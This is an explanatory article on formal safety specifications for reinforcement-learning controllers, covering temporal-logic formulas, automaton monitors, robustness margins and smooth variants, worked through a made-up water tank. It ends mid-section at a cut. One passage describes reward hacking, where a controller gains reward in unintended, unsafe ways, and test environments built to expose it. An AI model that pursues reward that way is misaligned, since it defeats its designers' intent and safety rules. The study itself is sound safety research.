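# Safety specifications for reinforcement-learning controllers, and how a violation differs from low reward

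## What are the controller, the objective and the specification?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program to maximise its total reward over time. Engineers use this method to build controllers, which are programs that operate systems such as a robot arm, a drone or the valves of a water supply. These systems can do damage, so their designers often write a safety specification as well as a reward. A safety specification is a formal rule that defines which of the system's possible behaviours are acceptable.

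### The controller and its objective

A reinforcement-learning problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it with five parts: a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. At each time step t, the controller observes the state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ. The environment, meaning everything outside the controller, then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and the controller receives the reward rₜ₊₁ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

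The controller is a function, which the literature calls a policy and writes as π. Alshiekh and colleagues define it as assigning one action to each state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it more generally, as a probability distribution over actions for each state, so the same state may lead to different actions at different times. Real controllers often have less information about the state than either definition suggests. For example, a controller whose only input is a level gauge acts on the gauge's reading even when the reading is wrong.

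A run is the sequence of states and actions in the order they occur, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Many authors call it a "trajectory" or "episode". The policy and the environment together determine a probability distribution over runs. Each starting state leads to exactly one run only when neither involves chance.

The return of a run, G, is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

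G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, at γ = 0.9 the third reward has a weight of 0.81, and at γ = 0 only the first reward counts. For tasks that never end, a γ below 1 keeps the discounted sum finite, provided the rewards are bounded.

Training aims for the policy with the greatest expected return, E_π[G], which is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. This average can hide rare runs with very low returns. For example, a controller with a return of −70 in 99 runs out of 100 and −1,000 in the other has an expected return of −79.3, so it ranks above a controller whose return is always −80.

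### The specification and its assumptions

Formal methods is the field of computer science in which researchers state requirements mathematically and try to prove that systems meet them. In this field, a specification is a set of permitted runs, and any run outside the set is a violation.

For some rules, a list of forbidden states would work just as well. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a tank whose level should never fall below one litre, which anyone can check from a single state. They also give the rule that whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds. Whether the controller may close the valve now depends on when the valve opened, so this rule has to apply to the whole sequence of states. Most useful sets of runs are far too large to list, so engineers usually describe them with a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always,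 next or eventually.

A rule about runs applies to the controller and its surroundings together. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a requirement that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. Whether this requirement is met depends on the pedestrians' movements as much as the vehicle's, so a tester has to examine both as one system.

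The definition extends from runs to systems. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, writes it as Traces(TS) ⊆ P, meaning that a system TS satisfies a property P exactly when every trace it can produce belongs to P. A trace is the record of what an observer can tell about a run, for instance "level below 1 litre" instead of the exact level. Whether a controller satisfies P therefore depends on what the environment may do, because that affects which traces the controller can produce.

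A specification is therefore incomplete without written assumptions about the environment: the possible starting states, the disturbances such as gusts of wind or surges in demand, and sometimes their probabilities. These assumptions vary between papers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as a proof that a controller, working in some environment, will generate compliant runs from every initial state in a given set. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) requires compliance against every strategy open to the environment within the model, so it doesn't use probabilities. Corso and colleagues assign a likelihood to each sequence of disturbances, so that a tester can look for the most likely failure and estimate how often failures occur.

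A worked example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how much the assumptions matter. A 100-litre hot-water tank with an inlet valve must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The researchers assume that water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. From the rules and these assumptions they compute a shield, a component that blocks any action after which a violation might become unavoidable. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 93 litres for three seconds can add 6 litres, which brings the tank to 99 if nothing flows out. If the researchers had assumed a maximum inflow of 3 litres per second, the same arithmetic would have put the cut-off near 90, with the safety rule unchanged.

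A guarantee of this kind holds only while its assumptions hold. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game between the controller and the environment, and they count it as a win for the controller if the environment does something that the assumptions exclude. The proof therefore doesn't cover events such as a burst pipe, which can still empty the tank.

### Why engineers state the rule apart from the reward

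Many designers build safety into the reward by subtracting points whenever the system enters an unsafe state. A separate safety rule lets them use what they know before training begins. In the hot-water example, they know the size of the tank and the limits of the valve, but they do not know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so they leave that to learning. Alshiekh and colleagues divide up self-driving in the same way. An engineer can write down in advance that a car must keep to its lane, stop at red lights and respect the speed limit, while the program can learn how a particular passenger would trade speed against smoothness.

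The designer must also choose the size of the penalty. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), a paper about a training algorithm, argues that too large a penalty can keep the program from exploring enough, while too small a one can have hazardous consequences. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a set of benchmark tasks, argues that folding safety into the reward leaves the designer to balance safety against performance, and that explicit constraints reduce this burden. Both arguments come from design practice, and they support the claim that a good penalty is hard to find, but not the stronger claim that none exists.

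The reward can also be wrong. In reward hacking, a program collects reward in a way that its designers did not intend. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes test environments built with this in mind, in which the policy with the highest reward is unsafe. In its other environments, the reward agrees with the safety rule. There, the paper's method, which enforces formal constraints while the program explores, produced no violations during training and reached final rewards competitive with or better than those of the unconstrained baseline, so enforcing the rule separately seems to have reduced reward little. Manganaris and colleagues object that reward functions are a poor way to state complex tasks that extend over time, which a logical formula can often state briefly.

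A more practical reason is that testing a controller for safety doesn't require knowing its reward. The formulation in Corso and colleagues contains a system, an environment, a model of disturbances and a safety property, but no reward. A water company could therefore test an outside supplier's controller without knowing what it was trained to maximise.

Training has to account for both the reward and the specification. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a prevalent approach, which is to maximise the expected cumulative reward subject to safety constraints. If φ is the specification, the strictest form of the problem is to maximise E_π[G] over only those policies π that satisfy φ. There are also looser forms, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected quantity, limits on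 a probability and limits that apply in every state.

A different arrangement places a safety filter between the controller and the machine, like the shield on the hot-water tank, and trains the controller to maximize reward with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this training eventually reaches the same task performance as training directly under the hard constraints. Filters are approximate in practice, and for that case the paper relies on benchmark experiments, reporting far fewer violations during training and performance that matched or exceeded that of standard constrained methods.

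### A water tank and four runs

We can follow all of this by hand with a simpler, made-up tank. It holds 120 litres and starts with 50. In each of four steps, consumers draw 20 litres and a learned controller sets a valve that adds anything from 0 to 50 litres. Pumping costs 1 per litre in steps one and three, and 3 per litre in steps two and four.

The state is the water level and the step number, which is needed because the price depends on it. The action is the inflow. The new level is the old level plus the inflow minus 20, except that it cannot go below 0 or above 120. The reward for a step is minus the price times the inflow. With four steps and no discounting (γ = 1), the return is minus the total cost of pumping.

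The safety rule requires the level to stay between 10 and 90 litres, inclusive. It applies to five readings, one at the start of the run and one at the end of each of the four steps, so the specification is the set of all runs whose five levels lie in that range. Its environment assumptions are that the level starts at 50 litres, demand is exactly 20 litres per step, and the pump delivers what the controller sets. Since nothing here is random, a controller that assigns one action to each state produces a single run, and its expected return is the return of that run.

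| Run | Inflow in steps 1–4 (litres) | Level at the start and after each step (litres) | Return | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 0, 30, 0 | 50, 70, 50, 60, 40 | −70 | kept |
| B | 10, 0, 20, 0 | 50, 40, 20, 20, 0 | −30 | **broken** |
| C | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | −160 | kept |
| D | 50, 10, 50, 0 | 50, 80, 70, 100, 80 | −130 | **broken** |

In run A the controller buys 40 litres in step one and 30 in step three, at a price of 1 per litre, for a total cost of 70. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cost of the later purchase would be multiplied by 0.81 and the return would be −64.3.

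Run B breaks the rule at the last reading, when the tank is empty. Run D breaks it after step three, when the level reaches 100. The tank can hold 120 litres, so nothing spills, and the level is back at 80 one step later. Run D is still a violation, because a single reading out of range puts a run outside the permitted set.

More than one controller could have produced Run C. One adds 20 litres at every step, whatever the level. Another fills the tank to 70 litres before the consumers draw their share. At a level of 50, that also means adding 20 litres, and from there the two controllers produce identical runs as long as demand stays at 20. If demand in step one were 30, the level would drop to 40 under both. If demand then returned to 20, the first controller would keep the tank at 40, while the second would add 30 litres in step two and bring it back to 50.

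## How is a safety requirement written so that a run can be checked against it?

We found that runs B and D broke the tank's rule by comparing five water levels with two limits by eye. But a simulation may have many thousands of steps, and a rule may be as vague as "if the level gets high, it must come down again soon". Before a program can check such a rule, someone has to decide what level counts as high and how soon it must come down, and then write the rule as a formula with only one meaning.

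### From a sentence to a formula

The smallest part of a formula is a predicate, a statement about a single state that is either true or false, such as level ≥ 10. Predicates combine using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). The tank's two limits together are (level ≥ 10) ∧ (level ≤ 90), which is true at a level of 80 and false at 100.

A predicate covers one moment, and a rule has to cover the whole run. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds four operators for this. If φ and ψ are formulas, then at any step of a run:

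- □φ ("always") means that φ holds now and at every later step.
- ◇φ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or at some later step.
- ○φ ("next") means that φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The tank's rule becomes □((level ≥ 10) ∧ (level ≤ 90)). ◇φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ, and □φ ("always φ") is short for ¬◇¬φ, since the level is always in range exactly when it is never out of range.

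The "next" operator, ○, can express the hot-water tank's rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. With one step per second, the formula is □((¬open ∧ ○open) → (○○open ∧ ○○○open)). Whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must also be open at the two steps after that.

The operator "until", written U, is stricter than the English word because it requires the second condition to hold eventually. Suppose a pump must stay off until the level falls to 30. The formula off U (level ≤ 30) is false for a run in which the pump stays off throughout but the level never falls that far. Engineers who don't mean to require the fall use a variant called "weak until".

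Operators can also be nested. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. "Keep returning to office 1" is written □◇O₁, which means that at every step the robot is either in office 1 or will visit it later. The conference-room rule is □(busy → ¬C). Without the brackets, "always" would apply only to "busy", and the formula would restrict the robot only if the room were always busy.

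Linear temporal logic counts steps, whereas physical systems run in seconds and litres. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes signals, meaning real-valued quantities that change over time. Each predicate compares a function of the state with a threshold, and each temporal operator has a time window [a, b], counted from the moment at which the formula applies. The tank's rule over its five readings is □[0,4]((level ≥ 10) ∧ (level ≤ 90)). A second rule for the tank, that whenever the level exceeds 75 it is back at 75 or below within one step, becomes

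□[0,4]((level > 75) → ◇[0,1](level ≤ 75)).

Choosing the time windows means settling questions that the English sentence leaves open. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011), which uses a closely related language called metric temporal logic, gives the example of a rule that if the temperature rises above 10 degrees and stays there for one minute, it should drop below 10 within two minutes and stay below 10 for 30 minutes. If the two minutes start when the temperature crosses 10 degrees, the window for the drop is [0,2], and a cooling system has one minute left to act once the first minute has passed. If they start when the first minute is over, the window is [1,3], and the system has two minutes left.

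### Why a finite simulation can show a safety violation

A formula of linear temporal logic describes runs that never end, but a simulation always stops, so whether a finite run can break a rule depends on the kind of rule. In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined both precisely in 1985. As *Defining Safety and Liveness* (2020) explains, their properties are sets of runs, like the specifications above, except that the runs are infinite.

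A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

The tank's rule is a safety property because once run D has reached 100 litres, nothing later can bring it back within the rule. "The level eventually reaches 85" is a liveness property. Run C stays at 50 throughout, but a longer version of it could still reach 85, so no simulation, however long, can show that a controller breaks this rule. A run satisfies the liveness rule as soon as it reaches 85, but no finite run can show that the level will stay in range for ever.

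Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The level reaches 85 within four steps" is a safety property because once four steps have passed without the level reaching 85, no later step can satisfy the requirement. Run C breaks it. Engineers often still call such a requirement liveness, or bounded liveness. For example, Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, require a simulated one-legged robot to exceed a speed of 0.5 within 15 time steps and call this the liveness part of the specification, although a finite run can break it.

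Many rules combine safety and liveness. The pump rule off U (level ≤ 30) is equivalent to two rules together. The safety rule is that the pump doesn't start before the level has fallen to 30, and the liveness rule is that the level eventually falls to 30. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. A tester can look for violations of the safety rule in simulation, but to check the liveness rule, the tester needs either a deadline or a mathematical argument about the system.

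Some researchers study rules that no finite run can break. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a class of these rules called absolute liveness specifications. They report that maximising the average reward over an endless run works better than discounting. For tasks that end, the usual approach is to redefine the temporal operators. *Reinforcement learning with temporal logic rewards* (Li, Belta and colleagues, first published in 2016) introduces a truncated temporal logic whose formulas apply to finite runs, so "always" means "until the run ends".

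### From a formula to a monitor

To check a run in progress, a program can turn the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each possible observation. *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) notes that mechanical procedures can translate temporal formulas into Büchi automata, which accept or reject infinite sequences. The automaton for the robot that keeps returning to two offices has three states, and it accepts a run if the run takes it through one particular state infinitely often.

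A simpler automaton can check a safety rule. It has a trap, a state it never leaves, and the run has broken the rule once the automaton enters that state. The tank's range rule needs only two states. The automaton starts in "OK", stays there while the readings are in range, and moves to "Broken" at the first reading out of range. The timed rule needs a third state because a reading above 75 violates the rule only if the previous reading was also above 75.

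| Current state | Next state if the level is 75 or below | Next state if the level is above 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm (the starting state) | Calm | Alert |
| Alert | Calm | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

On run D, with readings of 50, 80, 70, 100 and 80, the automaton goes through Calm, Alert, Calm, Alert and Broken. The level of 80 after step one does not violate the rule, because the level falls to 70 one step later. The final reading of 80 breaks the rule because it follows a reading of 100 and is still above 75.

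This monitor stores only which of its three states it is in, however long the run is. It also makes a rule about sequences as easy to check as a list of forbidden states, because once the designer adds the monitor's state to the tank's own state, the timed rule requires only that the combined system never enter a state marked "Broken".

A yes-or-no monitor gives the same verdict on a level of 90.1 litres as on a full tank of 120, and it gives no warning that a run at 89.9 was close to the limit. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) compared yes-or-no monitors with quantitative ones, which output a number, as sources of reward in training. In some environments, agents completed more of the task and trained faster with the quantitative monitors.

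### The robustness margin

The most common number for this purpose is the robustness margin, which many papers call robustness. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas defined it for metric temporal logic in 2009, and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler developed it for signal temporal logic in 2010. The margin of a predicate is the state's distance from the predicate's boundary, with a positive sign if the predicate is true and a negative sign if it is false. The margin of a longer formula is computed from the margins of its parts.

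| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| level ≥ c | level − c |
| level ≤ c | c − level |
| ¬φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| □[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ from t + a to t + b |

The margin of "and" is the smaller of its two parts' margins, because both parts must hold. "Always" applies "and" over time, so it takes the minimum, and "eventually" applies "or" over time, so it takes the maximum. To evaluate φ U ψ, for each time at which ψ might come true, the program takes the smaller of ψ's margin at that time and φ's lowest margin up to then. It then keeps the largest of these values. The margin of the whole run is the formula's margin at time 0.

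In the tank's rule, the margin at each reading is the distance to the nearer limit, and the margin of the run is the smallest of the five margins.

| Run | Levels | Margin at each reading | Margin of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 70, 50, 60, 40 | 40, 20, 40, 30, 30 | 20 |
| B | 50, 40, 20, 20, 0 | 40, 30, 10, 10, −10 | −10 |
| C | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 |
| D | 50, 80, 70, 100, 80 | 40, 10, 20, −10, 10 | −10 |

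Run C has the highest possible margin. Every run starts at 50 litres, which is 40 litres from either limit, so no run can have a margin above 40.

The timed rule takes one more step. "If the level exceeds 75, then it is back within one step" is equivalent to "the level is at 75 or below now, or it is within one step". Since the window [0,1] includes the present reading, the margin at each reading is the larger of 75 − level now and 75 − level at the next reading. On run D this gives:

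| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50 | 80 | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| 75 − level | 25 | −5 | 5 | −25 | −5 |
| Larger of this value and the next | 25 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |

The run's margin is −5, the smallest number in the bottom row. It comes from reading 3, where the level is 100 litres. The rule allows one step for the level to return, and after that step it is still 5 litres too high. The 25-litre excess at reading 3 doesn't count, because the rule doesn't limit how high the level may go before it returns.

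Papers differ on one detail of the definition. Abbas and colleagues measure the distance from the state to the boundary of the predicate. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) instead subtracts the predicate's threshold from its function. The two methods give the same result for level ≥ 10. If an engineer rewrites that condition as 2 × level ≥ 20, the difference doubles, but the distance stays the same because the permitted levels haven't changed.

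### When the time window runs past the end of the run

The last reading of run D is 80, and the deadline for the level to return falls one step after the run ends. The table's value of −5 for this reading comes from shortening the window to the one reading that exists, which is how Abbas and colleagues treat windows that run past the end. This choice doesn't affect the overall verdict on run D, because the run had already broken the rule at reading 3.

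In other runs it does. Suppose the controller in run A adds 40 litres in the last step instead of none, so that the levels are 50, 70, 50, 60 and 80. Only the last reading is above 75, and the shortened window gives the run a margin of −5. The run counts as a violation even though the controller still had a step left to bring the level down. If the simulation ran for one more step without inflow, the level would drop to 60 and the margin would be 15.

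A shortened window causes the opposite error with "always". If a valve must stay open for three seconds and the run ends one second after it opens, the shortened rule counts as satisfied. If a window lies entirely after the end of the run, Abbas and colleagues assign "eventually" a margin of minus infinity and "always" a margin of plus infinity.

Singh and Saha avoid the problem by requiring each run to be at least as long as the formula's horizon, which is how far ahead the formula refers. For nested operators, the horizon is the sum of the upper limits of their time windows. The temperature rule gives the temperature a window of [0,2] minutes to drop and then requires it to stay below 10 degrees for 30 minutes, so checking a single crossing takes 32 minutes of data. The tank's timed rule refers to time 5, but the last reading is at time 4. A tester can simulate one more step or apply the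 rule only to readings 0 to 3. With the second option, a controller that overfills the tank only in its last step would pass.

The three-state monitor does not determine whether a run that ends in "Alert" passes or fails. Such a run has neither broken the rule nor met the deadline, so a tester who has to count it as a pass or a failure needs a written convention.

### What the sign guarantees and what the size does not

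Abbas and colleagues restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas that a run complies with a rule if its margin is positive and breaks the rule if its margin is negative. If the margin is zero, the run may do either. For example, a level of exactly 90 has a margin of 0 for both the rule "at most 90" and its negation, "above 90", but satisfies only the first. Many papers count zero as compliance, which is correct for the tank because its limits are inclusive.

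A margin near zero can also be inconclusive when the run comes from a simulator that solves equations approximately, because the computed levels differ slightly from the model's true solution. Abbas and colleagues point out that a margin within this range of error doesn't show whether the requirement was met, and that the size of the error is often unknown.

The theorem also shows that changing a run's level by less than the size of its margin at every reading cannot change whether the run keeps the rule. Run A has a margin of 20, so any run whose level differs from A's by less than 20 litres at every reading also keeps the rule. Any run that differs from run D by less than 10 litres at every reading breaks it. Abbas and colleagues call the region within this distance of a run a robustness tube.

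However, the tube applies to the recorded levels, not to the disturbances that change them. Suppose consumers drew 28 litres per step instead of 20 while the controller kept to run A's inflows. The levels would be 50, 62, 34, 36 and 8, and the last of these breaks the rule. The error of 8 litres per step in the assumed demand adds up to 32 litres over four steps, which exceeds the margin of 20 litres.

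The size of the margin is also only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest run with the opposite verdict, and there may be no such run. For example, every level satisfies the rule "the level is at most 75 or at least 70". At a level of 72, its two parts have margins of 3 and 2, so the rule's margin is 3, even though no change in the level could break the rule.

Rules that combine quantities in different units create a larger difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues train a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with the rule that the cart stays within 0.1 of the centre of its track and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The margin is the smaller of the distances to these two limits, so it can never exceed 0.1. If the angle is in degrees, the cart's position almost always determines the margin. With the cart at the centre, the pole affects the margin only once it leans more than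 11.9 degrees. In radians, the limit of 12 degrees is about 0.209, and the pole starts to affect the margin at a lean of about 6.3 degrees. Changing the unit doesn't change whether a run satisfies the rule, but it changes which runs look close to failure.

Dividing each distance by a typical range for that quantity removes the units, but the ranges someone chooses determine how much of one quantity counts as equal to a given amount of another. A margin of 0.1 on a rule that mixes quantities is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the rule it came from.

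The minimum also depends only on the worst moment of a run. Suppose a controller fills the tank to levels of 50, 80, 100, 100 and 100. This run is above the limit at three readings and run D at only one, yet both have a margin of −10. Run B has the same margin, although its tank was empty rather than too full. To tell these runs apart, a tester would have to record when the violation occurred, how long it lasted and which limit the level crossed.

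### Revised definitions of the margin

The dependence on the worst moment causes a problem when the margin is used as a training reward. If a change in the controller improves every reading except the worst one, the margin stays the same, so the reward doesn't reflect the improvement. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They look for a replacement for the minimum that rises when any one of several equal parts improves, a property they call shadow-lifting.

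Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no definition of "and" for combining margins can be sound, idempotent and smooth at once. A definition is sound if the sign of the combined margin always matches the verdict. It is idempotent if combining equal margins gives the same margin, so 5 and 5 give 5. It is smooth if the combined margin has no jumps or corners, which helps gradient-based training.

In the proof, two parts of a requirement have margins a and b. When b is positive, soundness requires the combined margin to change sign where a does, so the combined margin must be zero wherever a = 0 and b > 0. Its slope in the direction of b is therefore zero at the point where a and b are both zero, and by the same argument so is its slope in the direction of a. If the combined margin is smooth, its slope along the diagonal a = b must also be zero at that point. This contradicts idempotence, which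 requires the combined margin of ε and ε to be ε and so requires a slope of 1 along the diagonal.

Each revised definition therefore gives something up. Varnai and Dimarogonas keep soundness and idempotence and accept corners where two parts tie for the lowest margin. Let m be the lowest of the margins ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. Their combined margin is

- Σ ρᵢ e^(−νdᵢ) / Σ e^(−νdᵢ) if m is positive,
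- Σ m e^(dᵢ) e^(νdᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ) if m is negative,
- 0 if m is zero.

Both fractions are weighted averages in which the lowest margin has the largest weight. As the constant ν (nu) grows, that weight increases and the result approaches the ordinary minimum.

They tested the new margin on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions, with 25 training runs for each setting. In successful runs, the new margin led to a compliant path 20 to 25 per cent sooner than the minimum did. But without extra guidance from the training method, only 60 per cent of runs with the new margin found a feasible solution, compared with 84 per cent with the minimum. With weak or strong guidance, all runs with either margin found one.

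Averages can also measure how long a violation lasts. Varnai and Dimarogonas, and Singh and Saha, both use the arithmetic-geometric mean margin for comparison. When a run breaks the rule, this measure replaces any positive margins with zero and then averages over all the readings. Before any rescaling, the average over five readings is −10/5 = −2 for run D and −30/5 = −6 for the run with three readings at 100 litres.

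Other definitions give up part of soundness for smoothness. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations chosen so that a positive value still guarantees compliance. However, a run that narrowly complies can have a negative value, an error that disappears only in the limit as the approximations become exact. Anyone using this measure to find violations would therefore have to recheck each negative value with the ordinary margin. The computation can also contain errors. *GradSTL* (2025) rules some of them out by specifying both the ordinary margin and a smooth version in Isabelle, software that checks mathematical proofs, and using it to prove soundness and the correctness of the slopes.

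Singh and Saha go further and drop soundness in both directions. They start from the fact that the minimum of two numbers is half of their sum minus the gap between them. For n margins, they add up all the margins, subtract a penalty based on the gap δ between the highest and the lowest, and divide by n:

(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

Here erf is the error function, a smooth curve that rises from 0 towards 1, so small gaps have a proportionally smaller penalty than large ones. The paper sets μ (mu) to 0.3, replaces δ with a smooth approximation, and calls the result SSS, for "smoothened summation subtraction". The value always lies between the lowest margin and the average margin.

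The table compares the definitions on the tank. All of them use the smaller of the distances to the two limits as the margin at each reading, and they differ only in how they combine the five margins. We use ν = 3 and μ = 0.3, as in the papers' experiments.

| Run | Safety rule | Minimum | Varnai and Dimarogonas | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | kept | 20 | 24.2 | 28 |
| B | **broken** | −10 | −9.96 | 6 |
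| C | kept | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | **broken** | −10 | −9.96 | 4 |

Under SSS, both violations score above zero. In run D the five margins add up to 70, the gap is 50, and (70 − 50)/5 = 4, so four good readings outweigh the bad one. The two compliant runs still rank above the two violations, but zero no longer separates them. SSS is also more sensitive to units than the minimum. If we measured the tank in cubic metres, kept μ at 0.3 and used SSS for the two limits as well, all four runs would score about 0.04, because the penalty for such small gaps is almost zero.

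Singh and Saha accept the loss of soundness because they want a reward for training, not a test of whether a run satisfies the specification. They argue that training on a specification too strict to satisfy can still lead to good behaviour, even though the margin stays negative throughout. That is a reasonable argument about training, but it doesn't justify judging a finished controller by SSS, and they score safety with the ordinary minimum instead.

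Their experiments cover six simulated robots that have to move forward, five of which must also stay within limits on height or joint angle. For each robot they trained controllers with five definitions of the margin as the reward, and then tested each controller on 100 random seeds. These are the results for the ordinary minimum and for SSS:

| Robot | Distance, minimum | Distance, SSS | Safe runs of 100, minimum | Safe runs of 100, SSS |
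|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 541.9 | no safety rule | no safety rule |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 99 | 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 99 | 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 99 | 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 100 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 99 | 100 |

Every robot travelled furthest when trained with SSS, and Ant, Walker and Swimmer travelled much further than with any of the other three definitions. The safety results were nearly the same for SSS and the minimum, since a difference of one run in 100 could easily be chance. The robots trained with SSS did not generally stay further from their limits either. The Walker's average margin was 0.59 with SSS and 0.71 with the minimum, although the paper's text says SSS had the highest margin on every robot except Ant and Humanoid. The results support SSS as a reward for making these robots move, but provide little evidence about whether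 it makes them safer.

The distances may also vary between training runs. The 100 seeds varied only the tests of a trained controller, so they don't show how much the results would change with retraining. In a separate comparison of training lengths, the paper lists a distance of 416 for HalfCheetah with SSS after one million steps, well below the 542 in the main results. The definition from Varnai and Dimarogonas reached 471 on the same robot, so the ranking there may depend on which training run is counted.

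The thresholds in the formula also affected training. In another test, Singh and Saha varied the forward-progress threshold in the Hopper's specification and left its safety limits unchanged. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the robot covered distances of 15.9 and 20.7 and kept the safety rule in all 100 runs. With thresholds of 1 and 2, it made no progress and broke the safety rule in every run.

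## When does a controller, rather than a single run, violate its specification?

The formulas and margins so far apply to one run at a time. But a controller can satisfy its specification in one run and violate it in the next because demand, wind or a sensor reading differs. To judge the controller itself, an engineer also has to decide how to combine the results of its runs.

Surges in demand make this necessary even for the small water tank. Suppose each of the four steps has an independent 2 per cent chance of a surge, in which consumers draw 40 litres instead of 20. A controller called Lean always adds 20, 0, 20 and 0 litres. Without a surge, its levels are 50, 50, 30, 30 and 10, so it finishes exactly on the lower limit, which the rule allows. A surge in any step brings the last reading below 10. Lean therefore breaks the rule in about 7.8 per cent of its runs (1 − 0.98⁴), and its pumping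 cost is always 40.

Another controller, Reserve, fills the tank before each draw to 70 litres when pumping is cheap and 50 when it is expensive, or as close as it can get with a pump limited to 50 litres per step. The tank therefore always holds at least 50 litres before a draw, so even a surge leaves 10. Reserve never breaks the rule under these assumptions, but it spends 60 in a run without surges, 20 more than Lean. Whether Lean's saving is acceptable depends on what it means for a controller to comply.

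### Every run and every state

Under the strictest definition, a controller π satisfies a formula φ if

for every permitted starting state s₀ and every permitted sequence of disturbances w, the run of π from s₀ under w satisfies φ.

Katoen's trace inclusion and the shield on the hot-water tank are both based on this definition. Under it, Reserve satisfies the specification and Lean doesn't. The probability of a surge doesn't matter as long as the assumptions permit one, so Lean would still fail if the chance were one in a million.

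Much recent work on training uses a state-wise constraint, written h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t ≥ 0, where h is positive in unsafe states. For the tank, h is the larger of 10 − level and level − 90. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) both use this form. Requiring the constraint to hold in every run is the same as applying the "every run" definition to the formula □(h ≤ 0). If the state includes the monitor's state, the constraint also covers the tank's timed rule.

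The state-wise form is useful in training because it can become a condition on the starting state alone. Li and colleagues define a safety value

V(s₀) = max over t of h(sₜ),

which is the worst violation in the run that starts at s₀. The run complies exactly when V(s₀) ≤ 0. For the tank, V is the robustness margin with its sign reversed, so it is −20 for run A and 10 for run D. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network that gives each state its own penalty weight. They argue that a single weight for all states tends to make a controller too cautious where there is little danger and leave it unsafe where there is a lot.

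Both papers assume that the system's dynamics are deterministic. With random disturbances, there may be no controller that complies in every run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models disturbances as Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. If such noise acts on the water level, the level has some chance of leaving the range from 10 to 90 litres under any controller, so every controller violates the specification under the strict definition. An engineer then must bound the disturbances or accept some violations.

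### A limit on the share of runs that violate

The most direct way to accept some violations is to limit their probability:

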